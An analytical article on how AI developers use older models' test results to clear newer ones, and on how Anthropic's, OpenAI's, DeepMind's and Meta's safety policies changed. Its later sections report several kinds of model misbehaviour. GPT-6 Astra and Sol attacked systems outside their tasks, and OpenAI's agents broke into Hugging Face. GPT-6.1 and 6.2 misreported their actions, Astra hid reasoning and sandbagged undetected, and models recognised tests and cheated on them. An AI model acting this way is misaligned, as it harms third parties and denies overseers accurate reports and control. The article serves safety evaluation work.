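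Evaluators used METR's projection from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a safety argument. For April 2026, it put the upper limit on the time horizon of OpenAI's models at 13 hours 25 minutes. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. The projection covered only OpenAI's models, so this result doesn't prove it wrong. But if Anthropic had relied on the same limit for its own models, its buffer would have been too small within six months.

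### When growth itself speeds up

All these methods assume that the next few months will resemble the past. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that they may not. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main estimate that, since October 2025, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its version of Epoch's index, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

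METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. A rule that requires a test after a fixed increase in compute would therefore allow much more capability growth between tests than before, even if the company followed it exactly.

In the 100-point example, growth that is 1.9 times as fast raises the expected gain from 10 points to 19. The chance that an older model at the alert threshold of 71 has a dangerous successor then rises from 1 percent to about 20 percent. If growth is 2.8 times as fast, the chance is about 75 percent. To bring the chance back to 1 percent, the developer would have to lower the threshold to 62 in the first case and 53 in the second, assuming the spread stays the same.

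The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method, and was 1.4x when METR included other developers' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine the evidence closely because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that publishing the causes of the speedup could help others go faster.

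Unreleased models made much of the difference. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic's own estimate had been at least 1.5x six weeks earlier, and was about 1.7x in a later system card. Developers therefore have better information than outsiders for sizing a buffer, but even their estimates can change within weeks.

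In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Barnett and Thiergart had warned in 2024 that AI-driven research could raise capabilities faster than human evaluators could keep up. A developer whose models may have reached that point needs to test more often, because even a wider safety buffer may already be out of date if it is based on last year's growth.

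### Where a developer can size the buffer

Automated tests of software and hacking skills give a developer the best chance of using evidence to decide how large a safety buffer should be. The developer can run the same tasks on every model, add harder ones before scores approach the maximum, and measure how much each model improved over the last. If the training method stays much the same, those improvements are a reasonable guide to how much the next model will improve.

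A developer may need data from more past models than it expects to estimate how much growth varies. In the 100-point example, the alert threshold of 71 assumes that the developer knows the standard deviation of growth is exactly 5 points. If it has instead estimated those 5 points from a few past gains, it needs a wider margin, because a small sample can make growth look more regular than it is. Statisticians calculate this margin using the t-distribution. The threshold falls to about 69 with ten past gains, 63 with five, and 44 with three.

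Few developers release ten leading models before changing their training methods. They can get more data by testing checkpoints at regular intervals, but gains within one training run tend to be similar and of little use in predicting what a new method would do.

For laboratory trials with novices, the buffer is mostly a guess. A company that runs a trial once or twice a year has only a few results, and with 20 people in each group, each result may be wrong by more than 20 percentage points. The company can't measure the growth in capabilities between two such trials, let alone how much that growth varies. It could test every model on biology questions and use the scores to predict the trial results, but it would need several larger trials to find out whether the predictions are accurate.

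A new training method also makes the size of the buffer a guess, even on a test with a long record. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o was no guide to how much reasoning training would add. The developer knows when it has changed its method and can then stop relying on the older model's result, but it gets no notice when an outsider finds a better way to use a model that is already public.

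## What have the leading companies committed to, and how has it changed?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both initially published figures for how far a model had to be from danger when it triggered a warning. Both later dropped those figures, and OpenAI never had any. All three still have rules about testing, but the rules now leave more to each company's judgement, including how close a model may come to the danger threshold.

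| Policy | What calls for a full assessment | Published distance from danger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (September 2023) | 4x effective compute, or three months | 6x |
| Anthropic, version 2 (October 2024) | 4x effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A report every three to six months, plus an analysis of any release that is significantly more capable | None |
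| OpenAI (December 2023) | 2x effective compute, or a major breakthrough in methods | None |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A new frontier model, or another release that could plausibly reach a danger threshold | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 1 (May 2024) | 6x effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | 6x, or three months |
| Google DeepMind, versions 2 to 3.1 (from February 2025) | Regular tests, with no fixed interval | None |

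### Anthropic drops the 6x buffer

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 15 October 2024 and split testing into two steps. The company first does a quick preliminary assessment to check whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it assessed in full. It has to run the full dangerous-capability assessment only if it is. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model meets this standard after either a 4x increase in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky fields, or six months' worth of better fine-tuning and elicitation. If a model meets neither criterion, "no further testing is necessary", although the executive in charge of the policy can still order a full assessment.

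Suppose Anthropic fully assesses a model in January and finishes another in April with 3x the effective compute. It can release the April model based on the January results. If it then trains a third model with 3x the effective compute of the April model, that model has 9x the effective compute of the January model and needs a full assessment. Each new model is compared with the last one assessed in full, so several small increases can't add up to a large one without another full assessment.

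This is still the buffer strategy, because Anthropic can use an older model's results to approve a newer one. But Anthropic dropped the rule for how far below the danger threshold the older model had to be. It must instead make a case that the model it assessed is "sufficiently far" below. If it can't, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold and apply stronger safeguards. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which is better than a fixed list of tests that a model might pass for the wrong reasons.

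But the case mostly concerns the model that Anthropic assessed. The company has to show that this model is unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available post-training methods, and it leaves headroom in case someone steals or fine-tunes the model in the following months. The policy covers a successor with up to 4x more effective compute only by requiring Anthropic to make "informal forecasts" of how much further training and elicitation will raise the scores before the next round of tests. In a footnote, Anthropic says it will try to improve these forecasts so that they "can be relied upon for risk judgments", which implies that they couldn't be at the time.

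No particular forecast stops a release or a training run. If a model is "just barely below" a threshold, the executive in charge may, but doesn't have to, limit further training to less than 4x until stronger safeguards are ready. In the earlier 100-point example, the company would publish its testing schedule and its allowance for missed ability but settle the allowance for growth in private.

Anthropic partly fixed a problem with its first policy. It planned to measure effective compute on data relevant to the dangers, such as coding and science, so a model that improved mainly in those fields would be more likely to trigger a test. The measure still applied only to pretrained models. Anthropic could not quantify gains from post-training, so it used the amount of time that had passed instead.

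### The lapses Anthropic reported

When it introduced version 2, Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the old rules and listed four lapses:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some tests left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
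- In one field, it hadn't designed the tests to establish the 6x buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The late tests probably did little harm, and the company thought the extra days had improved them. The last two are more serious because they compound each other: weak elicitation uses up part of the buffer, and in one field nobody had established how large the buffer was. There, Anthropic relied on observations and "rough predictions", which it thought acceptable while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It published this reasoning a month after OpenAI released o1-preview, which departed from the earlier pace of progress.

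According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the company didn't repair the buffer because specific methods could become outdated as research moved on, and because the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. The company lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter one had pushed teams to run tests often instead of making them more thorough.

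If models' time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 1.7x in three months and 2.8x in six. A developer that moves from a three-month interval to a six-month one therefore needs a larger buffer. Anthropic removed its figure for the buffer in the same revision.

Anthropic kept one alarm with a concrete level. It could rule out both of its thresholds for automated AI research by showing that a model couldn't yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This worked only while models couldn't do such tasks. By February 2026, METR had put Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent time horizon at over five hours, and Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out even the lower threshold with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

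### Version 3 reports on a group of models

Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026 and no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, argues that if one company pauses while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and doesn't commit Anthropic to following the industry recommendations on its own.

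The main document Anthropic produces under the policy is now a Risk Report, which covers the company's models together and argues that the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and the policy says they "will not be published with each new model release". For a release between reports, version 3.4 requires a separate analysis only if Anthropic determines the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. The policy doesn't define "significantly", whereas version 2 used a threshold of 4x.

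Anthropic can release a modest upgrade without publishing a separate risk analysis for it. Each Risk Report covers models up to a date that can be 30 days before publication, and the next report may not come for another six months. An upgrade released the day after that date could therefore be in use for about seven months before a Risk Report covers it. Even when a model is significantly more capable, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it deploys the model, but doesn't have to finish a particular test on the final version first. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from then to publish an analysis.

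In 2026, Anthropic also changed the comparison in a way that made a separate analysis easier to avoid. Under version 3.0, it compared a new model with those in the latest Risk Report. Under version 3.4, it compares the new model with any model whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in a system card. Suppose a gain of 10 points counts as significant, and the latest Risk Report covers a model that scores 50. Anthropic releases a model that scores 61, with a separate analysis, and then one that scores 69. Under version 3.0, the last model needs a separate analysis because it scores 19 points more than the model in the Risk Report. Under version 3.4, it doesn't need one because it scores only 8 points more than the model that scored 61.

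This is reasonable if the company analyzed the second model thoroughly. If the analysis was brief, the company is measuring growth from a model it never examined closely.

A schedule based on dates also doesn't adjust when progress speeds up. Anthropic illustrates a doubling in the rate of progress with effective compute that normally grows 9x a year and then grows 81x. Over six months, effective compute would grow 3x at the normal rate, which is within the original 6x buffer, and 9x at the doubled rate, which exceeds it. Version 2's rule would have required a new full assessment after six months at the normal rate, because of the calendar limit, but after less than four months at the doubled rate, because effective compute would already have grown 4x. Version 3.4 instead relies on Anthropic to notice that a particular model has become significantly more capable.

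Risk Reports can also use older models as evidence about behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the models it covers, given experience with earlier Anthropic models. (Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.) The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". This is the main weakness of any inference from an older model, especially one about behaviour. The report also uses alignment tests of the covered models themselves, so its argument doesn't depend entirely on this inference.

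### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

Anthropic gave forecasts a larger role in its threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if, among other conditions, the company observes "or expect[s]" a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic can therefore cross the threshold before any model has shown the ability to automate AI research.

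*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in a share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then amended the document on 10 November 2026 to say that it had. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic concluded that this newly released model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

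Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. An early determination gives the company time to act, as an alert threshold does. Anthropic's policy is less clear about what the company must do next. It requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. If only future models are expected to cross it, a report on current models may not trigger the review.

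Anthropic had already let METR review the research section of the August report. METR assessed models dated 15 July and published its review 113 days later, on 5 November. It judged the risk low. But according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The review was valuable, but it came too late to affect how Anthropic handled those models over the summer.

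### OpenAI moves the check from compute to the release

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute doubled or methods had a major breakthrough. A model could be released only if it scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and developed further only if it scored "high" or lower. The doubling rule determined how often OpenAI tested, but it wasn't a safety buffer because it didn't specify how far below the limit a model had to score before the company could skip testing its successor.

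The breakthrough clause could have covered a model like o1, whose reasoning training may have added little to its total compute. But OpenAI decided for itself what counted as a breakthrough. The framework also didn't specify which version of a model OpenAI had to test, so it could test near-final checkpoints, as it did in 2024.

The April 2025 revision instead covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, along with other new or updated deployments that have a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. A "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one needs them during development too. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge the change and check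 that it doesn't add much to the overall risk.

Under these rules, a new flagship model gets its own assessment. A small update to an existing model can rely on the earlier results if OpenAI thinks the update has no plausible chance of crossing a threshold. This works like a safety buffer, because OpenAI is assuming that the update added less ability than the gap between the earlier model and the threshold. OpenAI doesn't have to publish an estimate of the added ability or the gap.

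OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and on 18 August the company said it was rewriting the framework. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI also gave a broader reason: its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first outlined in 2023. The same day, OpenAI described new rules for work inside the company. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that advanced models that can use outside tools now need enhanced monitoring, and that a new system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.

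These measures apply well before there is a release candidate. In September, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training and said it was working on a framework to codify them. In November, it set out its protections by stage: sealed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring before and during internal use, and defences against misuse once the public has access. A rule about which model to test before release covers only the last stage. During the research stage, OpenAI has to rely on earlier models or early checkpoints, so it needs some form of safety buffer even if its release rule is based on direct testing.

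### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind kept its early warning evaluations when it revised its framework in February 2025, but no longer published the 6x and three-month figures. Each test now has an alert threshold, which a model should reach before it might cross a critical level between rounds of testing. The company can test more often or move the threshold if faster progress makes its buffer too small.

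This clearly states the buffer strategy and is more flexible than version 1. If a model stays below the alert threshold, its results are meant to hold until the next round of testing, even if Google DeepMind releases a somewhat better model before then. Google DeepMind has since added a check for material changes in capability. But the framework doesn't specify a score for the threshold, how far the threshold is from the critical level, or when the next round will happen.

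Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, is organised around outcomes. Meta describes a catastrophe, such as the spread of an engineered pathogen, and asks how far a model would uniquely enable someone to cause it. If the model would help significantly but not enough to carry out the attack, Meta rates it "high" risk and won't release it until safeguards reduce the risk. If the model would uniquely enable the attack, Meta stops development. This is closer to direct testing, because the decision depends on the model Meta wants to release. The word "uniquely" also makes the result depend on what else is available. If a competitor has already released a model with the same ability, Meta's model may no longer uniquely enable an attack, even though its capabilities haven't changed.

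### The 2024 classification against later rules

Stein-Perlman's description of Google DeepMind as a company that relies on a safety buffer is still accurate, and his complaint about missing numbers still applies. The company published some numbers in version 1 and then withdrew them, so outsiders know less about the size of its buffer in 2026 than they did when he wrote.

He was largely right about Anthropic's version 2 as well, which he called at best a very weak form of the buffer. It lets an older model's results clear a new one after up to 4x growth, but relies on informal forecasts to show that 4x is safe. Version 3 is harder to classify. Anthropic may test a new model as thoroughly as it likes, but the policy requires only a periodic argument about all its models and a decision about whether a new one is much more capable. A model released between reports depends on the analysis of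 an older model, with no alert threshold or limit on growth.

OpenAI's written policy matches his description more closely than it did in 2024, when he had to infer that the company relied on testing the actual model. The 2025 framework explicitly includes an assessment of each new frontier model, but it doesn't settle his other complaint, that OpenAI left too little time to do the testing well.

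### Is a buffer without a number worth anything?

Anthropic's objections to a fixed number are good ones. Its original 6x buffer only looked precise, since the company never showed how it translated into a test score. A wrong figure can also do harm if staff spend their time meeting a deadline instead of finding out what the model can do. The right buffer also changes with the pace of progress. If METR is right that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast in 2026 as before, any figure from 2024 would be badly out of date.

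These are reasons not to fix one number in a policy for years, but they don't rule out publishing a current estimate with each assessment. Anthropic could state how far below the threshold it thinks a model is, how much it expects the next one to improve and how uncertain it is about both. If the uncertainty is too large for the older model's result to be useful, readers would learn that too, and the company would have a reason to test the new model directly.

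A published number also lets people find out when a company has missed it. Anthropic's policy once contained a three-month deadline and a 6x buffer, so the company could report that it was three days late and had failed to establish the buffer in one field. Version 3.4 sets no limit on growth, so nobody could report that a release had exceeded it. The policy provides for an outside review roughly once a year, but the reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were sound.

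thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls version 3 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so he thinks the policy ultimately depends on trust in Anthropic. He also agrees with the commentator Peter Wildeford that voluntary self-governance will have largely failed if Anthropic leads the industry but falls short of the standards it recommends for everyone.

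*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next safety level. Version 3.4 requires a delay only for highly capable models, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or if all the relevant competitors have strong protections that Anthropic has yet to match. GovAI adds that frameworks like this have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Vague terms in a company's policy could therefore shape what regulators accept.

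Version 3 doesn't rely on trust alone. Anthropic must share its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can report suspected violations anonymously, and it can't stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Employees who know how capable the next model is may notice a misleading report sooner than an outsider with a published formula would. But they can only object that a judgement is wrong, and managers can dismiss that more easily than an objection that a limit was missed.

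### What companies do without being required to

Companies sometimes do more than their policies clearly require. OpenAI ran most of its o3-mini tests on the version it launched, although its framework at the time didn't clearly require that. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. Anthropic's policy required such a report only for models that had crossed the lower research threshold. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but wrote the report anyway because it didn't want to rely solely on that determination.

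The report was a sensible response to a result near the threshold. Anthropic had publicly committed to it when launching an earlier model, but the commitment was not in the policy itself. Reading only the policy would therefore have led someone to underestimate how much Anthropic did for Opus 4.6, and they might have assumed from the report alone that every future model would get one.

Companies have also held back models when no testing rule required it. OpenAI's thresholds concern capabilities, but it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because of how the model behaved. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's rules on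 Risk Reports don't require such a pause, though its policy lets the company pause whenever it thinks it should. Those rules also don't specify a test result the next model must achieve before releases resume, so the company is free to decide when to restart them.

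## What can an older model's results show once it has passed the danger threshold?

Once an older model scores above the alert threshold, the developer can't use its result to clear a new model for deployment and has to test the new model more precisely, add safeguards or wait. If the older model has also passed the danger threshold, more precise testing is unlikely to help, because the new model has probably passed that threshold too.

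In the 100-point example, suppose a developer tests a model directly and it scores 92, which is over the limit of 88. Adding 5 points for ability the test missed brings the model's expected ability to 97, with about a 16 percent chance that it exceeds the danger threshold of 100. The developer hasn't shown that the model has the dangerous ability, but can't rule it out. A successor that gains the usual 10 points has almost a 90 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, so the developer could spend months settling the question for the first model and still need safeguards for the second.

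### Adding safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third of its AI Safety Levels, ASL-3. It hadn't determined that the model had passed the threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Anthropic now says the ASL-3 protections include classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and tighter security.

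OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use software on a user's behalf. It treated the launch as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and did the same for GPT-5 a few weeks later. According to the wording reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to web pages, OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

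Older models' hacking scores gave OpenAI some warning. Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models* reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on hacking exercises in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. OpenAI then warned that its upcoming models might reach the High level. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in hacking, again as a precaution. A month later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it built on that model's safeguards for its first general-purpose model at that level. An alert threshold is supposed to give this kind of early warning. Scores had risen 49 points in three months and, at 76 percent, could not rise that much again, so OpenAI had good reason to prepare before it had a model that was clearly High.

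Precautionary ratings make sense because adding unnecessary safeguards does much less harm than leaving out necessary ones. But classifiers added as safeguards sometimes block biologists and security researchers doing legitimate work. A company that has already added safeguards also has less reason to pay for a large trial with novices, so nobody may ever find out which model first had the dangerous ability.

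### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's next threshold for hacking is "Critical". A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, High but not Critical.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that tests of Astra over the previous few days had shown large gains. The night before publication, the company had concluded it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

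OpenAI also kept testing. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of the material in training, so the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than Sol and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke through the defences of both. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. By then the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, trained it to refuse more harmful requests and added monitoring that could stop it mid-task. The release began on 3 September.

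OpenAI ran more precise tests, added safeguards and waited, all within 25 days. But it started only after seeing Astra's results, when some of the work on Astra was already under way without the controls that a Critical model needs. An alert threshold for Sol's results, or for those of an early Astra checkpoint, could have given the company time to prepare those controls.

Whether Sol's results would have triggered an alert depends on the size of the buffer. The security company Irregular tested both models on long, multi-stage hacking scenarios. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 27 percent for Sol and 59 percent for Astra. If a developer had set the danger threshold on this test at 50 percent and used a 20-point buffer, the alert threshold would have been 30 percent. Sol scored below that, so the developer would have cleared Astra, which was 9 points past the danger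 threshold. A buffer large enough to cover the actual 32-point gain would have put the alert threshold at 18 percent, which Sol exceeded.

### A buffer for the next threshold

A model that has passed one threshold may still be far below the next. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, had passed its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not its second. A model passes the first, which is the usual threshold, if it can significantly help people with only basic technical training. It passes the second if a team with millions of dollars could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who know how to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

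Because Opus 5.5 needs safeguards at the first threshold, Anthropic should assume that any successor of similar or greater ability needs them too, and it can focus on testing them. For the second threshold, Anthropic can still use the buffer strategy for the successor if Opus 5.5 is far enough below it.

Anthropic needs harder tests to measure that distance. A model that already gets nearly everything right on novice-level questions can't improve much on them, even if it becomes much better at designing a weapon. OpenAI uses separate tests for its two biology levels, High and Critical. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra showed scores falling slightly on the High-level tests and rising slightly on the Critical-level ones. OpenAI rated the model High, and thezvi doubted that it was Critical but wasn't confident.

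A wrong answer about the second threshold would have only a limited effect on Anthropic's own safeguards. If a model crosses it, the company plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. It recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry. Developers should be able to stop even well-funded teams from reliably jailbreaking the model, and their security should roughly match the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

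OpenAI has no hacking threshold above Critical, so a model that has reached Critical can become much better at hacking without crossing another one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break into it. In results published in December, Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at a cost of $429, and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168.

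Real networks may be harder to attack than Zero Energy, which had no human defenders and where a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the comparison between the models still matters. Sol scored zero, so a developer would have needed to test it on an easier network to get any warning of what its successor could do. OpenAI gave both Astra models the same rating, but the second was almost three times as fast, so safeguards that were adequate for the first may not be adequate for the second.

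### Behaviour can get better and worse at once

Once a model has a dangerous ability, safety depends on whether the model uses that ability when it shouldn't and whether the safeguards stop misuse by the model or a malicious user. Behaviour is harder to predict than ability, as Sol and GPT-6 Astra show.

Before Astra's release, AISI gave it hacking tasks in a simulation and checked whether it attacked targets outside those tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a serious attack of this kind in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol. At those rates, a tester who ran each model ten times would have about an even chance of seeing at least one such attack from Sol and a 97 percent chance of seeing one from Astra. The classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity were off.

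OpenAI found the opposite on a different test. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach and staged an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do this in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. Other results from OpenAI also favoured Astra:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
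|---|---|---|---|
| Completed an attack outside its task (AISI's simulation) | 6.3% | 29.2% | Worse |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems (OpenAI's staged test) | 56% | 0% | Better |
| Refused harmful hacking requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% | Better |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in a simulation of 54,218 internal tasks | 73 | 34 | Better |

AISI counted completed attacks, so Astra's greater skill may explain part of the increase, as Sol might have tried and failed more often. But AISI found that Astra engaged in various kinds of unauthorised attack activity at a higher rate than Sol, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation. Some models may also have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI considered the main limitation of its results.

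Another possibility is that OpenAI fixed the failures it knew about. It had focused on getting Astra to respect explicit restrictions and stay within its task, and it based its staged test on a known incident. AISI tested the model in a different situation. Improvement was uneven even in OpenAI's own simulation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra had fewer serious flags overall but more for searching for passwords and other credentials.

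AISI had also found no completed attacks by GPT-5.5, an older model, but this is weak evidence that its true rate was lower than Sol's, and so of a steady rise across the three models. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that GPT-5.5 went through a smaller set of tests. Another measure showed no clear trend. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of hacking tests in which successive OpenAI models broke the rules to get the answer: 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 percent for Sol. A developer couldn't use such figures to set a buffer for the next model, because they give no reason to expect either a rise or a fall.

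Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. It could also do badly on a test without being detected when OpenAI instructed it to. Astra seemed to misbehave less in OpenAI's tests, but one of the main ways of catching misbehaviour had become less reliable.

### Could GPT-6 Astra's results have revealed the problem with GPT-6.1?

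The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its tasks and misreporting its actions, and that the model scored worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations that OpenAI didn't name.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggested the opposite. The company had called it its most aligned model to date, partly because it stayed within its authorised task far more often than Sol. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected GPT-6.1 to be better still. In AISI's simulation, even GPT-6 Astra sometimes exceeded its task. That was a reason to test its successor for the same behaviour, but it couldn't have shown that the new model would be worse.

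A change in training might have been a better clue. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model was better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain of OpenAI said it was difficult to get a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. If OpenAI had been training the model to give up less easily, it had a reason to check whether the model would also exceed that scope. OpenAI still needed to test GPT-6.1 itself to measure the effect, and at the end of September it had not yet established the cause.

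OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release followed a brief pause in training the company's most capable systems. OpenAI says in system card passages quoted by thezvi that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. GPT-6.1 had a similar reporting problem, but the quoted passages don't establish that the cause was the same.

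The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes "about as well" less reassuring. Suppose neither model misbehaves when it recognises a test. The older model recognises half its tests and misbehaves in 20 percent of the rest, so evaluators see misbehaviour in 10 percent of tests. The new model recognises three-quarters and misbehaves in 40 percent of the rest. Evaluators again see misbehaviour in 10 percent of tests, although the new model is twice as likely to misbehave when it thinks the situation is real.

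### Which evidence carries over?

Evidence that a model's weights are secure carries over best to a newer model. If a developer has shown that outsiders can't easily copy files from its servers, that evidence doesn't depend on which model the files contain. But the developer still has to reconsider who might attack the servers. A more capable model is more attractive to thieves, and one that is good at hacking could attack the servers from inside. The required security standard may also rise, as it does between Anthropic's two thresholds.

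Knowledge of threats, such as which steps in making a weapon are hardest and which groups might attempt them, also remains useful because it is about the world rather than a particular model. This knowledge becomes less relevant when a model passes a higher threshold, because the main concern may shift from novices to trained teams.

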